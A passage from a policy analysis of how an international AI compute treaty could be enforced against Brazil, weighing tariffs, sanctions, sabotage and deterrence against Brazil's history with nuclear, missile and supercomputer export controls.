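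Lower limits would also affect more people. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, inspectors would have to reduce the permitted cluster from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three to maintain the same protection. Eventually they would need to monitor home computers, which MIRI considers undesirable and perhaps impossible. Brazil would face a more immediate problem, because a council on which it had no vote could ban a model that was legal when Brazil joined.

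Conversely, a limit could stay too low after the danger has passed. Companies and governments that benefited from it could lobby to keep it. The five-year term Finke proposes would reduce this risk, because supporters would have to persuade the other members to renew the limit. But developers who expected it to expire could spend the last year preparing for a race.

### What happened in September 2026

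These proposals seemed remote from politics until 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He wanted independent auditors to check AI companies and countries to cooperate on rules (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). An Anthropic employee had resigned days earlier over the technology's dangers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed that the pace should be slower, all within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

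Amodei wanted progress to be slow enough for safety work to keep up, a much milder aim than MIRI's. A slowdown confined to the leading companies would suit Brazil quite well. If they stopped enlarging their training runs, the roughly 240-fold gap in compute between them and Macaíba would no longer grow fivefold a year, and Brazil would not have to give anything up. But the leaders would have little reason to accept a slowdown for long if China, or anyone else, was catching up.

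The companies could have slowed down without a treaty. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI said it would not do so this year. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (2026) reports that within days the industry was openly divided over whether to coordinate.

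Fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two leaders met at the White House on 24 September and launched a formal dialogue on AI, but did not resolve their competition over technology (ChinaFile, *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

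The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). This appears to be a new name for AI in general, not an endorsement of MIRI's concerns. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the summit produced no binding agreement and that Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is".

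An incident channel is still a plausible first step. In MIRI's sketch of the path to its treaty, the United States and China begin with joint declarations and secure lines between officials, then tell each other about large training runs, and only later negotiate limits and inspections. The two governments have now agreed to some of the early measures. Brazil would be affected mainly by the later ones, which the United States and China would first negotiate between themselves.

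## Pressure on a country that refuses

Suppose other governments learn that Brazil is training a model above a treaty's limit, and Brazil openly continues. They would have to persuade Brazil to stop, even though it has already heard their objections, or stop the training themselves. A large training run takes about 90 days, so it matters how quickly each measure works. The table gives rough judgments of each measure.

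| Measure | Who could use it against Brazil | Cost to the sender | Effect on a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending chip sales | The United States and its partners; China for Huawei chips | Lost sales, perhaps to a rival supplier | Almost none once the chips are installed |
| Ending cloud services | Mainly the United States and China | Lost revenue and trust | Immediate if Brazil rents the chips |
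| Tariffs | Any large customer | Higher prices at home, retaliation | Probably too slow |
| Financial sanctions | Mainly the United States | Other countries reduce their use of the dollar | Blocks purchases, but not a machine already running |
| Sabotage | States with strong intelligence services | Low unless somebody traces it | Days or weeks |
| Military attack | The United States and perhaps a few others | Deaths, and possibly a war | Hours once ordered |

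Withholding chips from a country works best before they are delivered. The Macaíba machine could take well over a year to arrive, which gives foreign governments plenty of time to object.

A cloud company could stop a rented training run immediately, and Gupta points out that no international rule requires it to give notice. Brazil could resume training elsewhere if its engineers had kept a recent copy of the weights. The US government could also order American companies to end all cloud services in Brazil, but that would mostly hurt businesses and public services that had nothing to do with the model.

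### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

The United States has recently put Brazil under prolonged economic pressure over matters other than AI. On 30 July 2025, President Trump added 40 percentage points to the tariff on many Brazilian goods, bringing it to 50 per cent. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) gives as the main reasons the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, whom prosecutors accused of plotting a coup after he lost the 2022 election, and Brazilian court orders requiring American social media companies to remove posts and users. The Trump administration had already revoked the visas of Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court justice behind many of those orders, and of his allies on the court.

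Trump threatened to match any Brazilian retaliation with further tariffs, according to Supply Chain Dive. But he exempted many products from the start, including orange juice and Embraer's planes, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Delays 50% Brazil Levy, Excludes Orange Juice, Embraer* (2025).

The tariffs did not stop Brazil's Supreme Court from sentencing Bolsonaro to 27 years in prison in September 2025. Brazilian shipments of coffee and beef to the United States fell sharply, which added to steep price rises for American shoppers (Bloomberg's *Trump Tariff Cut May Ease Pain for US Coffee and Beef Lovers* (2025)). Brazil had supplied about 30 per cent of America's coffee. On 20 November, Trump lifted the extra 40 per cent tariff on coffee, beef, fruit and other foods to bring down consumer costs, according to Fortune's *Brazil hails ‘historic victory’ after months of pressure* (2025). Three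 months later the US Supreme Court ended what remained of these tariffs, ruling that the emergency law Trump had used does not authorise tariffs (McCarter & English's *The US Supreme Court Decided That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*).

The administration tried again under a different law, and a 25 per cent tariff took effect on 22 July 2026. It complained about Brazil's treatment of American technology companies, weaker enforcement against corruption, and farming on illegally logged land, according to CBS News' *U.S. to impose 25% tariffs on Brazilian imports over unfair trade practices*. This time it exempted coffee, beef and orange juice from the start. *Brazil Awaits US Tariff Offer After Lula Win* (Silva, 2026) reports that by October, duties of 25 and 37.5 per cent covered $10.8 billion of exports. That is about half a per cent of Brazil's economic output.

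Brazil's government called the new tariffs unfair and offensive and warned that it might respond in kind (Scripps News' *Brazil threatens reciprocal tariffs after US targets imports* (2026)). Lula then made defending Brazilian sovereignty a theme of his election campaign and called his opponent, Bolsonaro's son Flávio, "Trump's candidate". It is hard to say how much this helped him. The result was close, and *Lula beats Bolsonaro to win Brazil presidential election* (Falconer, 2026) cites a Brazil specialist who thought both candidates had concentrated on corruption allegations. But Lula won, so the tariffs didn't turn enough voters against him to remove him from office.

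A month after the election, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, proposed further tariffs on Brazilian sugar and finished aircraft. He said they were "intended to help bring Brazil to the table", according to Xinhua's *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports* (2026). He also said Brazil had made no significant progress on the American complaints. Europa Press' *EEUU esboza nuevos aranceles contra Brasil* (2026) reports that Brazil refused to yield to threats but still offered to negotiate. Brazil said Washington had promised to send terms for a trade deal but had never sent them. Brazil believes the real aim is to make it change its digital trade rules, its preferential trade agreements and Pix, its public instant-payment system.

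### What the tariffs suggest about AI

Tariffs like these might not make Brazil give up its AI supercomputer, even if giving it up made financial sense. A 25 per cent duty on $10.8 billion of exports comes to $2.7 billion a year. If Brazilian exporters had to absorb all of it, they would lose 14 times the price of the Macaíba machine each year. But governments don't treat demands like this as purely financial. Brazil has so far put up with the tariffs rather than change Pix, and a national AI project might be just as easy to defend as a matter of sovereignty.

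The comparison is imperfect because Lula could not order the courts to drop the case against Bolsonaro, whereas his government could cancel a training run. The United States was also acting alone. China buys more from Brazil than the United States does, so if both enforced a treaty, Brazil would have much more to lose and fewer places to sell its goods.

Even then, tariffs would probably be too slow to stop a training run that had already begun. If Brazil had started a 90-day run when the first tariffs took effect, on 6 August 2025, the run would have finished on 4 November, two weeks before Trump removed the tariff on coffee. The 2026 tariffs need more preparation. Greer's latest proposal goes to a public hearing on 14 January 2027, 50 days after he announced it. Tariffs make more sense as a threat while a country is still planning its data centre, or as a punishment that discourages other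 countries.

Financial sanctions could work faster. Many international payments are in dollars and pass through American banks, so the United States could make it very hard for the project's managers to pay foreign suppliers. A completed machine would keep running, though, and the government could still pay for its staff and electricity in reais.

Research on sanctions gives similar reasons for doubt. The best-known study, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007) by Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg, covers 204 episodes from the twentieth century and counts 34 per cent as at least partly successful. The rate was about half for sanctions aimed at a modest change, such as the release of a prisoner, but 30 per cent for those aimed at a major change of policy. In 1997, the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only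 five. He thought military force had decided the outcome in many of the others.

Both counts may understate how well sanctions work, because a government that gives in to a private threat may never appear in the data. Judging by these rates, a demand that Brazil drop one large training run would probably have a better chance than a demand that it abandon sovereign AI.

### Threatening the machine

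Economic pressure punishes a country but doesn't directly stop its AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a more direct approach, in which states threaten to disable each other's dangerous AI projects. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is the founder of the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

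Their argument starts from a state that is close to building superintelligence. If it loses control of the system, its rivals are in danger. If it keeps control, it can dominate them. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and because each state expects this, none makes the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China are already in this position. They describe an escalating series of actions:

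1. Spies find out what a project is doing, for instance by breaking into employees' phones or messages.
2. Hackers or insiders covertly spoil the training data or weights, or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons hit the data centre or its power plant.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

Covert sabotage has a precedent in Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Sabotage may work particularly well against AI training, because training runs often fail on their own and engineers may blame an ordinary fault. The damage depends on when they notice. Developers save copies of the weights as they train, so an obvious failure might set them back only a few days. If they discovered at the end that somebody had been corrupting the data all along, they could lose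 the whole 90 days.

Macaíba would be easy to sabotage because it has many users whose accounts an attacker could steal. The attacker would also face few consequences, at least until somebody traced the sabotage. But Brazil could repair the machine and start again, so the attacker would have to keep breaking in.

### The conditions for deterrence

MAIM works only if rivals can see a dangerous project, disable it and convince others that they would. Hendrycks and colleagues would supplement spying with inspections, partly to prevent attacks on data centres that only serve customers. They think large projects will remain vulnerable because missiles can reach any data centre above ground. Building underground could take three to five times as long, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. To make the threats believable, governments would explain in advance how they would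 respond to each provocation. Governments would also keep large numbers of chips away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states, who might not respond rationally.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is therefore mostly about great powers seeking dominance and about outlaws, and Brazil is neither. Its computer would be visible and vulnerable, but Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable ones, and training a Portuguese language model is not an attempt to dominate other countries. The threat would also be largely one-sided. The United States could disable Brazil's only large AI computer, while Brazil could do comparatively little to American projects, so MAIM applied to Brazil would be ordinary coercion by a stronger state.

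*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but finds several weaknesses. Threats of sabotage could lead to military escalation, and although they might delay the most advanced systems, they are unlikely to halt AI permanently. If developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and other saboteurs, governments in a crisis would have to choose between doing nothing and firing missiles at a data centre.

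AI projects may also become harder to detect. As algorithms improve, a cluster too small for satellites to spot will be able to train more capable models, and rivals might not learn about it in time to threaten the country building it.

### Strikes on Amazon's data centres

The war between the United States and Iran has shown that commercial data centres are easy to hit. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third, in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure. The Uptime Institute, which advises the data-centre industry, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

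Iranian drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf and cut their power. Amazon divides its data centres in the Emirates into three zones, and the attack knocked out two. It disrupted about 60 services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, and Kahn (2026) reports outages in banking and payments. Cloud customers can move their work to another region, but a country training a model on a single national supercomputer could not.

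Later in March, Iran named 18 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, as legitimate military targets because of their contribution to the war against it. Gupta notes that seven of the 18 finalised agreements in May to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. They did so even though Iran had shown that it could carry out its threat. They had strong commercial and political reasons to work with their own government, as a Brazilian laboratory would.

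Iran was also already at war. It attacked the Gulf states after a major assault by the United States and Israel, so hitting data centres added fairly little to its risks. A government that bombed a data centre in Brazil would start a conflict.

### Would anyone attack Brazil?

The United States is the only obvious candidate to sabotage a Brazilian project. China has the means, but it is unlikely to want to destroy the Rio computing centre, which Huawei is helping to build. An American attack on that centre could kill Chinese engineers as well as Brazilians, in a city of more than six million people. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting large data centres in remote places for this reason. An attack on Macaíba would be somewhat less dangerous, but the machine there would still be in a science park near a state capital.

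The attacker would gain very little today by destroying the machine. It would already own much stronger models than Brazil could train, and Brazil could regain the lost capability by downloading a model. A Brazilian president could reasonably conclude that the threat was a bluff.

Some history supports that conclusion. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Governments have bombed nuclear sites since then, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and the United States did in Iran in 2025, but they regarded those countries as enemies. Brazil, by contrast, is a democracy that trades with every country that might have to enforce a treaty.

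Supporters of a treaty like MIRI's can reply that this reasoning assumes governments will keep their current beliefs. If the leading governments became convinced that a superintelligence could kill everyone, they would not care much who owned it or whether the owner was a democracy. They would treat a banned training run in Brazil as a threat to their survival. Brazil's leaders might well share that fear and never start the run, so nobody would have to carry out a threat against Brazil.

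Better algorithms strengthen this reply, because they could let a machine like Macaíba match Grok 4 in roughly two to four years and later go well beyond it. If the leaders halted for a long time, a project that looks harmless now could eventually produce the world's most capable model. The threat of force would then be more believable than it is today.

But the belief would have to be widely shared and apply to the particular machine. The United States and China have already trained far larger models than Brazil could, and no catastrophe followed. Their officials would need to persuade Brazilians that a smaller run had become dangerous, perhaps using evidence about new algorithms they would rather keep secret. If Brazil's government remained unconvinced, it would see two countries threatening violence to protect their lead.

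The enforcers would struggle to deny this if they kept their own models, as MIRI's draft allows. They could answer that they had also stopped training, which would be a real sacrifice. A government that continued its own frontier projects while threatening Brazil's could not give that answer, and other countries would probably be reluctant to join its sanctions.

The great powers' recent behaviour does not help. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 countries endorsed a non-binding declaration on the responsible use of military AI. Gupta points out that neither the United States nor China signed it, although a treaty would need their restraint most.

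## Brazil's earlier nuclear, rocket and computer programmes

Since the 1950s, foreign governments have at various times refused to sell Brazil centrifuges, rocket technology and supercomputers. Brazilians call this *cerceamento tecnológico*, or technological denial. Fernandes uses a definition that covers any effort, formal or informal, by states, international organisations or companies to restrict others' access to sensitive goods. Brazil's responses have varied. It built uranium centrifuges in secret, but waited and negotiated for a weather supercomputer.

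### A fuel guarantee that did not last

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level, so governments worried about nuclear weapons have tried to limit who owns centrifuges. As early as 1953–54, the United States blocked the transfer of three German centrifuges to Brazil, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Brazil's Nuclear Kaleidoscope*.

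The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides its members into two classes. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons but promise to work towards disarmament. All the others promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Brazil considered this unequal and refused to join for 30 years.

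Brazil at first relied on American technology. In 1971 it ordered its first power reactor, Angra 1, from Westinghouse, with a US guarantee of enriched fuel. Washington withdrew the guarantee a few years later, both because India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and because enrichment capacity was short, partly as a result of an American dispute over privatisation. The US Atomic Energy Commission declared its contracts for 45 foreign reactors conditional, and Brazil's talks with Westinghouse on a $10 billion order for up to twelve reactors collapsed. As with the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, foreign customers suffered from a decision that had a lot to do with American domestic concerns.

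In 1975 West Germany agreed to build up to eight reactors in Brazil and to transfer technology for the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment. The United States pressed West Germany hard to drop the sensitive parts, and the Soviet Union reportedly did the same. West Germany kept the agreement but offered only the "jet nozzle" method of enrichment, which was far from ready for industrial use. The Carter administration later suggested that Brazil postpone enrichment indefinitely in return for guaranteed fuel. Brazil's foreign minister objected that this would leave the country permanently dependent.

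Carter also restricted arms transfers to Brazil in 1977. Brazil's military government responded by ending its military agreement with the United States, according to Velho General's *Origens militares da industria nacional de informatica* (2021).

The pressure on West Germany was fairly effective. After 15 years of cooperation, Brazil had little more than an unfinished reactor and an unsuccessful enrichment programme, according to the Carnegie Endowment. But the disappointing results helped persuade Brazil's armed forces to try on their own.

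### Centrifuges in secret

In the late 1970s the military convinced the government to start a secret nuclear programme alongside the civilian one. The air force worked on enriching uranium with lasers, and the army worked on a reactor that might have produced plutonium. Both projects eventually failed. The navy wanted fuel for a nuclear-powered submarine and chose to enrich uranium with centrifuges. With 60 engineers and 120 technicians, it had built two centrifuges by 1981 and was running nine by 1984.

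Historians still disagree about whether Brazil was trying to build a bomb. The secret programme allegedly included researching weapon design and digging a deep shaft. Matias Spektor, a Brazilian historian, found that the military offered the country's leaders a weapons option at least three times but never got permission to proceed.

Fewer than 200 people had reproduced the centrifuge, a technology that the United States first kept from Brazil in the 1950s. Centrifuges are hard to build, but a country with good engineers and machine shops can make them without a factory like TSMC's. Brazil could not reproduce an H100 chip this way. The knowledge needed to train a model is more like the centrifuge, because a small team can rediscover much of it.

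### Why Brazil accepted inspections

The usual explanation for Brazil's change of course is democracy. Civilian presidents took office in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. The two countries, long-standing nuclear rivals, signed a joint declaration on nuclear policy, also in 1985. Brazil's 1988 constitution restricts nuclear activities to peaceful purposes. President Fernando Collor shut down the secret programme in the early 1990s.

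But Brazil and Argentina had already begun to improve relations under their military governments. Their worst quarrel was over the Itaipu dam, which Brazil was building with Paraguay on a river that flows into Argentina. They settled the dispute in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement the next year.

Foreign export controls also brought Brazil and Argentina together, an effect the suppliers had not intended. Both had trouble importing nuclear equipment, and their 1985 declaration presented cooperation as a way to cope with these difficulties. An Argentine ambassador had argued for supporting Brazil's German deal because, if the Americans stopped it, Argentina's programme would be next. Working together also gave both countries a way to reduce foreign suspicion.

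In 1991 Brazil and Argentina created a joint inspection agency, ABACC, which sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. An agreement adding IAEA inspections took effect in March 1994, and Brazil joined the NPT in 1998, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor.

Governments repeatedly cut the budget for the navy's work during the 1990s, which slowed it, but none cancelled it. Outside pressure had also delayed the nuclear programme without ending it. The settlement with Argentina was probably the most important reason Brazil accepted inspections, because it made secrecy less useful and let each country check the other on equal terms. By 1998 Brazil had already renounced the bomb and opened its sites, so joining the treaty required it to give up fairly little.

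An AI treaty would have trouble repeating this because Brazil has no obvious regional rival in AI with which to exchange inspectors. Under MIRI's draft, Brazil would also receive inspectors from two far stronger powers and have no vote on whether those powers are inspected.

### What Brazil would not give up

Brazil still enriches uranium. The navy leases its technology to the state company that runs a fuel factory at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. When IAEA inspectors visited in 2004, panels hid part of the centrifuges. Brazil said it was protecting commercial secrets, and the dispute lasted until that November, according to NTI's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions*.

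Brazil has also refused to sign the Additional Protocol, a stricter inspection agreement that the IAEA introduced after Iraq hid a weapons programme from it. Ordinary inspections mostly check the nuclear material a country has declared. The protocol gives inspectors wider access so they can also look for undeclared material and activities.

In May 2026 Brazil called such protocols "voluntary, sovereign instruments" and insisted that the nuclear powers' duty to disarm is inseparable from other countries' duty not to acquire nuclear weapons (*Statement by the Permanent Representative of Brazil to the Conference on Disarmament*, 2026). Argentina has also rejected the protocol, as Costa notes in a study of the two countries' nuclear diplomacy.

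This is a bad sign for any AI treaty that depends on finding hidden chips. Brazil would probably let inspectors visit a declared machine like the one planned for Macaíba. A search for undeclared clusters would be much more like an inspection under the Additional Protocol, and Brazil would probably ask what the United States and China had already given up.

The nuclear submarine has also survived, at least as a plan. In the early 2010s Brazil expected to have it by 2025. *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that it is now due in 2038 and that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year, which would pay for a new Macaíba computer every year. Foreign governments did not cause the latest delay, since France is helping to build the hull and Brazil is designing the reactor itself. Successive governments have been unwilling either to cancel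 the submarine or to pay enough to finish it, and a national AI programme could easily end up in the same position.

President Lula talks about the two projects in similar terms. On 19 August 2026, the day before he announced Brazil's AI package, he visited the navy's enrichment laboratory with his science minister. He promised to find the money for the submarine and said that a country of Brazil's size could not keep its head bowed all the time, according to Bahia Notícias' *Lula defende enriquecimento de urânio para fins pacíficos e acelera submarino nuclear*.

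### A satellite launcher that looked like a missile

In 1987 the United States and six allies created the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal agreement to restrict missile exports. Its members normally refuse to export rockets that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, or the main parts of such rockets. The restriction includes satellite launchers, because they can be adapted to carry warheads. Brazil was developing a launcher called the VLS and needed foreign technology for it.

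Suspicion of Brazil had some basis, since about 40 per cent of its arms exports between 1985 and 1989 went to Iraq. In testimony titled *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts*, the Wisconsin Project, an American group that campaigned for tighter controls, accused Brazil of converting all its space rockets into missiles for export. The group criticised the US State Department for licensing an American company to heat-treat the VLS's casings. It also complained, in *The Brazilian Bomb*, that European companies were offering Brazil rocket technology to win satellite launches.

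To reassure Washington, Collor told President George H. W. Bush in October 1991 that he would create a civilian space agency, but this did not get Brazil's space projects off an American list for stricter controls. In *Cable from Ambassador Ricúpero to Brazilian Foreign Ministry*, Ricúpero (1992) called the listing inconsistent with Brazil's "clear progress on non-proliferation".

Before joining the MTCR in October 1995, Brazil promised not to make, import or export long-range missiles for weapons of mass destruction, and passed a law to control exports of sensitive technology. It could keep the VLS. Its arms industry had already collapsed after losing its Iraqi customers, so Brazil gave up less by making the promise than it would have ten years earlier.

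The launcher never reached orbit. Two flights failed, in 1997 and 1999, and in 2003 a rocket ignited on the launch pad and killed 21 people. Export controls had made parts and expertise harder to obtain, but the programme was also short of money, so it is hard to say how much difference the controls made. Fernandes still lists the growing number of dual-use products denied to Brazil as a problem, even though Brazil has joined the regime.

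### Supercomputers and weapons fears

The same fears affected American computer exports, because weapon designers can use simulations in place of many physical tests. In an April 1990 Washington Post article, a critic of computer exports cited a US Department of Energy estimate that designers needed about 180 tests to develop the high-explosive part of a nuclear weapon in the 1950s, but fewer than five with modern computers.

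IBM wanted to sell Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft maker, a processor that would upgrade an existing machine to a supercomputer. The Los Angeles Times' *Brazil Computer Sale Splits U.S. Officials* (1990) reported that the Commerce and State departments supported the sale, while the Energy Department and the arms control agency reportedly opposed it. Iraq had just invaded Kuwait, and 23 Brazilian arms experts were still working in Iraq. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Designing the Third World Bomb*, Embraer was also involved in turning a Brazilian space rocket into a nuclear-capable missile.

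In December 1990, the White House (1990) announced that Bush had approved several pending computer exports to Brazil, India and China, on condition that strict safeguards kept the machines in civilian use. It did not name the buyers. The following June, the United States and Japan agreed to consult each other before selling a supercomputer to any country of concern, such as one outside the NPT. The White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (1991) defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million operations a second, a speed thousands of times lower than that of an ordinary phone today.

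These controls delayed a computer for weather forecasting. Brazil's space research institute, INPE, began negotiating for it in 1987, mainly to predict droughts and storms. *Políticas da Meteorologia no Brasil* (Miguel, Escada and Monteiro, 2016) describes a long diplomatic effort to win over American officials and Congress. In April 1991, Japan blocked the export and demanded safeguards. It did not release the machine until December 1993.

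The computer, an NEC SX-3, had a peak speed of 3.2 billion operations a second, according to TOP500. Brazil did not try to build a substitute. INPE's researchers had been running experimental forecasts on another Brazilian institution's supercomputer. In early 1994 six INPE specialists spent five months in the United States adapting their software on an SX-3 in Houston, which the Japanese supplier let them use remotely.

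This is probably the closest precedent for Macaíba, since INPE was a public institution with an obvious civilian need and its computer still took more than six years to arrive. A delay like that would be far more damaging in AI, because if the leaders' training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would increase more than 15,000-fold in six years.

Brazil also objected to American checks on goods after delivery. A cable from the Brazilian Foreign Ministry (1992) describes a meeting in Brasília that September. A Brazilian official said there, unofficially, that such checks could amount to enforcing American law on Brazilian companies in Brazil. The Americans said that the Western allies' export control committee wanted closer cooperation with five countries, including Brazil, Malaysia and Thailand. All three now need American licences for advanced AI chips.

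### The protected computer industry

Brazil itself shut foreign companies out of part of its market for ordinary computers. In the 1970s a group of engineers and officials who wanted technological independence persuaded the military government to reserve the smaller-computer market for Brazilian companies, though large mainframes still came from abroad. By 1979 the national industry earned 23 per cent of the country's computer revenue. The informatics law of 1984 extended the protection for eight years.

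The United States opened a trade case in September 1985, claiming that Brazil's restrictions had cost American manufacturers $1.5 billion in sales over the previous few years. In November 1987 President Ronald Reagan announced tariffs worth $105 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Imposes $105 Million in Tariffs on Brazilian Products*. Brazil had refused to license Microsoft's MS-DOS because a Brazilian company sold a similar program. Brazil then passed a law protecting software copyright and accepted a newer version of MS-DOS. The tariffs never took effect, and Brazil kept its restrictions on hardware.

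Those restrictions ended mainly because Brazilians disliked the results. Local computers often cost two or three times as much as foreign ones, and many people bought smuggled machines. *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (Luzio and Greenstein, 1995) found that Brazilian microcomputers improved quickly but did not catch up with the best foreign ones in price and performance. Collor took office in 1990 promising to open the economy, and the protection ended in October 1992.

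Brazil's demand for control over its computers therefore weakened once customers could see what they were giving up by not buying foreign ones. A national AI model that was clearly worse than foreign models might lose support in the same way. But Brazilians could make that comparison only because foreign companies were eager to sell to them. If the United States had refused to export computers to Brazil, the local industry would have had a much better argument for protection and might have lasted longer.

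### How many states got the bomb

Brazil is one of many countries that considered nuclear weapons but did not acquire them. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 states that at least explored the possibility, of which 17 started a weapons programme and ten acquired weapons. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up those they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

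Six of the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons, counting Israel, had them before the NPT opened for signature in 1968. Only India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have joined them since. That is a much better outcome than President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963, when he warned that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

The treaty is only part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons. Some states relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection, and others decided that a bomb would make them less safe. Brazil's leaders never approved one, so export controls were not tested there against a determined attempt. Pakistan and North Korea made such attempts and succeeded, although both were much poorer than the countries trying to stop them. Controls seem to work best by causing delays, which give a government time to lose interest. Brazil might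 lose interest in a frontier model fairly easily, but it is less likely to give up on having useful AI under its own control.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) conclude that non-proliferation combined with rules on use is the only multilateral approach to powerful military technology with a strong historical precedent. They warn that it might work less well for AI than it has for nuclear weapons. The table compares the two technologies.

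| | Nuclear weapons | AI | Which is easier to restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian value | Electricity and medicine, with specialists handling the material | Everyday work in most fields | Nuclear weapons |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own fissile material | Anyone with the weights can copy a model | Nuclear weapons |
| Line between permitted and forbidden | Enrichment level, with fixed physical limits | Training compute, which means more as algorithms improve | Nuclear weapons |
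| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips | AI, at least for large projects |

Brazil could renounce nuclear weapons and keep its reactors, its medical isotopes and even its submarine project, and hardly anyone's daily life changed. A regime that denied Brazil most advanced chips would affect hospitals, banks and universities, all of which would complain to the government. A treaty that capped only the largest training runs would be closer to the nuclear bargain, because Brazil would be giving up something it does not have and may never be able to afford.

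The biggest difference between nuclear technology and AI is probably how easily a model can be copied. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which then needed years to build a plant and produce enough uranium. Somebody who stole a model's weights could run it the same day with a few servers. Inspectors can also weigh uranium and notice if some is missing, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place.

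The line between civilian and military uranium enrichment is not sharp. By the standard formula for enrichment work, a country that makes reactor fuel at 4 per cent has already done about two-thirds of the work needed for weapons-grade uranium. At 20 per cent, slightly above the level Brazil is expected to use in its submarine, it has done about 90 per cent. Inspectors accept this because they can measure the enrichment level and because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink every year. A compute limit is less stable because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

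Chips are the strongest part of the comparison. Belfield reports that each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' control list has six to 59 manufacturers, while many stages of the AI supply chain have only one to three. Brazil has large uranium reserves and learned to enrich what it mined, but it has no comparable way to make an H100. But companies buy millions of AI chips for ordinary business, so a few thousand can go missing almost unnoticed. Chip controls should therefore be better than nuclear controls at preventing a large project and worse at preventing a small one.

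The NPT also placed relatively few demands on the strongest states. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons, and the most intrusive inspections have mainly applied to regional powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. The United States and China would therefore be doing something new if they stopped frontier training. If they exempted themselves, Brazil would have the same objection to an AI treaty that kept it out of the NPT for 30 years.

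## Offering access in exchange for restraint

In the 1970s Brazil turned down guaranteed reactor fuel because it did not want to depend on the supplier forever. An AI treaty could make a similar offer. Brazil would promise not to train frontier models, and the leading countries would give it something in return. Brazil would give up little by making that promise today, but better algorithms will make the option of training such a model more valuable, so Brazil would want a reward that lasts as long as the promise.

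The supplier could cut off access at any time, but a country that had gone ten years without a training programme could not restart one quickly. The value of any offer therefore depends partly on how easily the supplier could withdraw it.

### What a state could receive

The simplest offer is guaranteed access to foreign models over the internet. Leicht recommends that governments negotiate framework agreements with the large developers, covering government use and the terms for private companies. Brazil's agreement, for example, could limit how long Brazilian users wait for a model after its American release, and reserve computing capacity for them. But the developer could still slow the service and blame a shortage of chips, or the US government could order it to cut off access.

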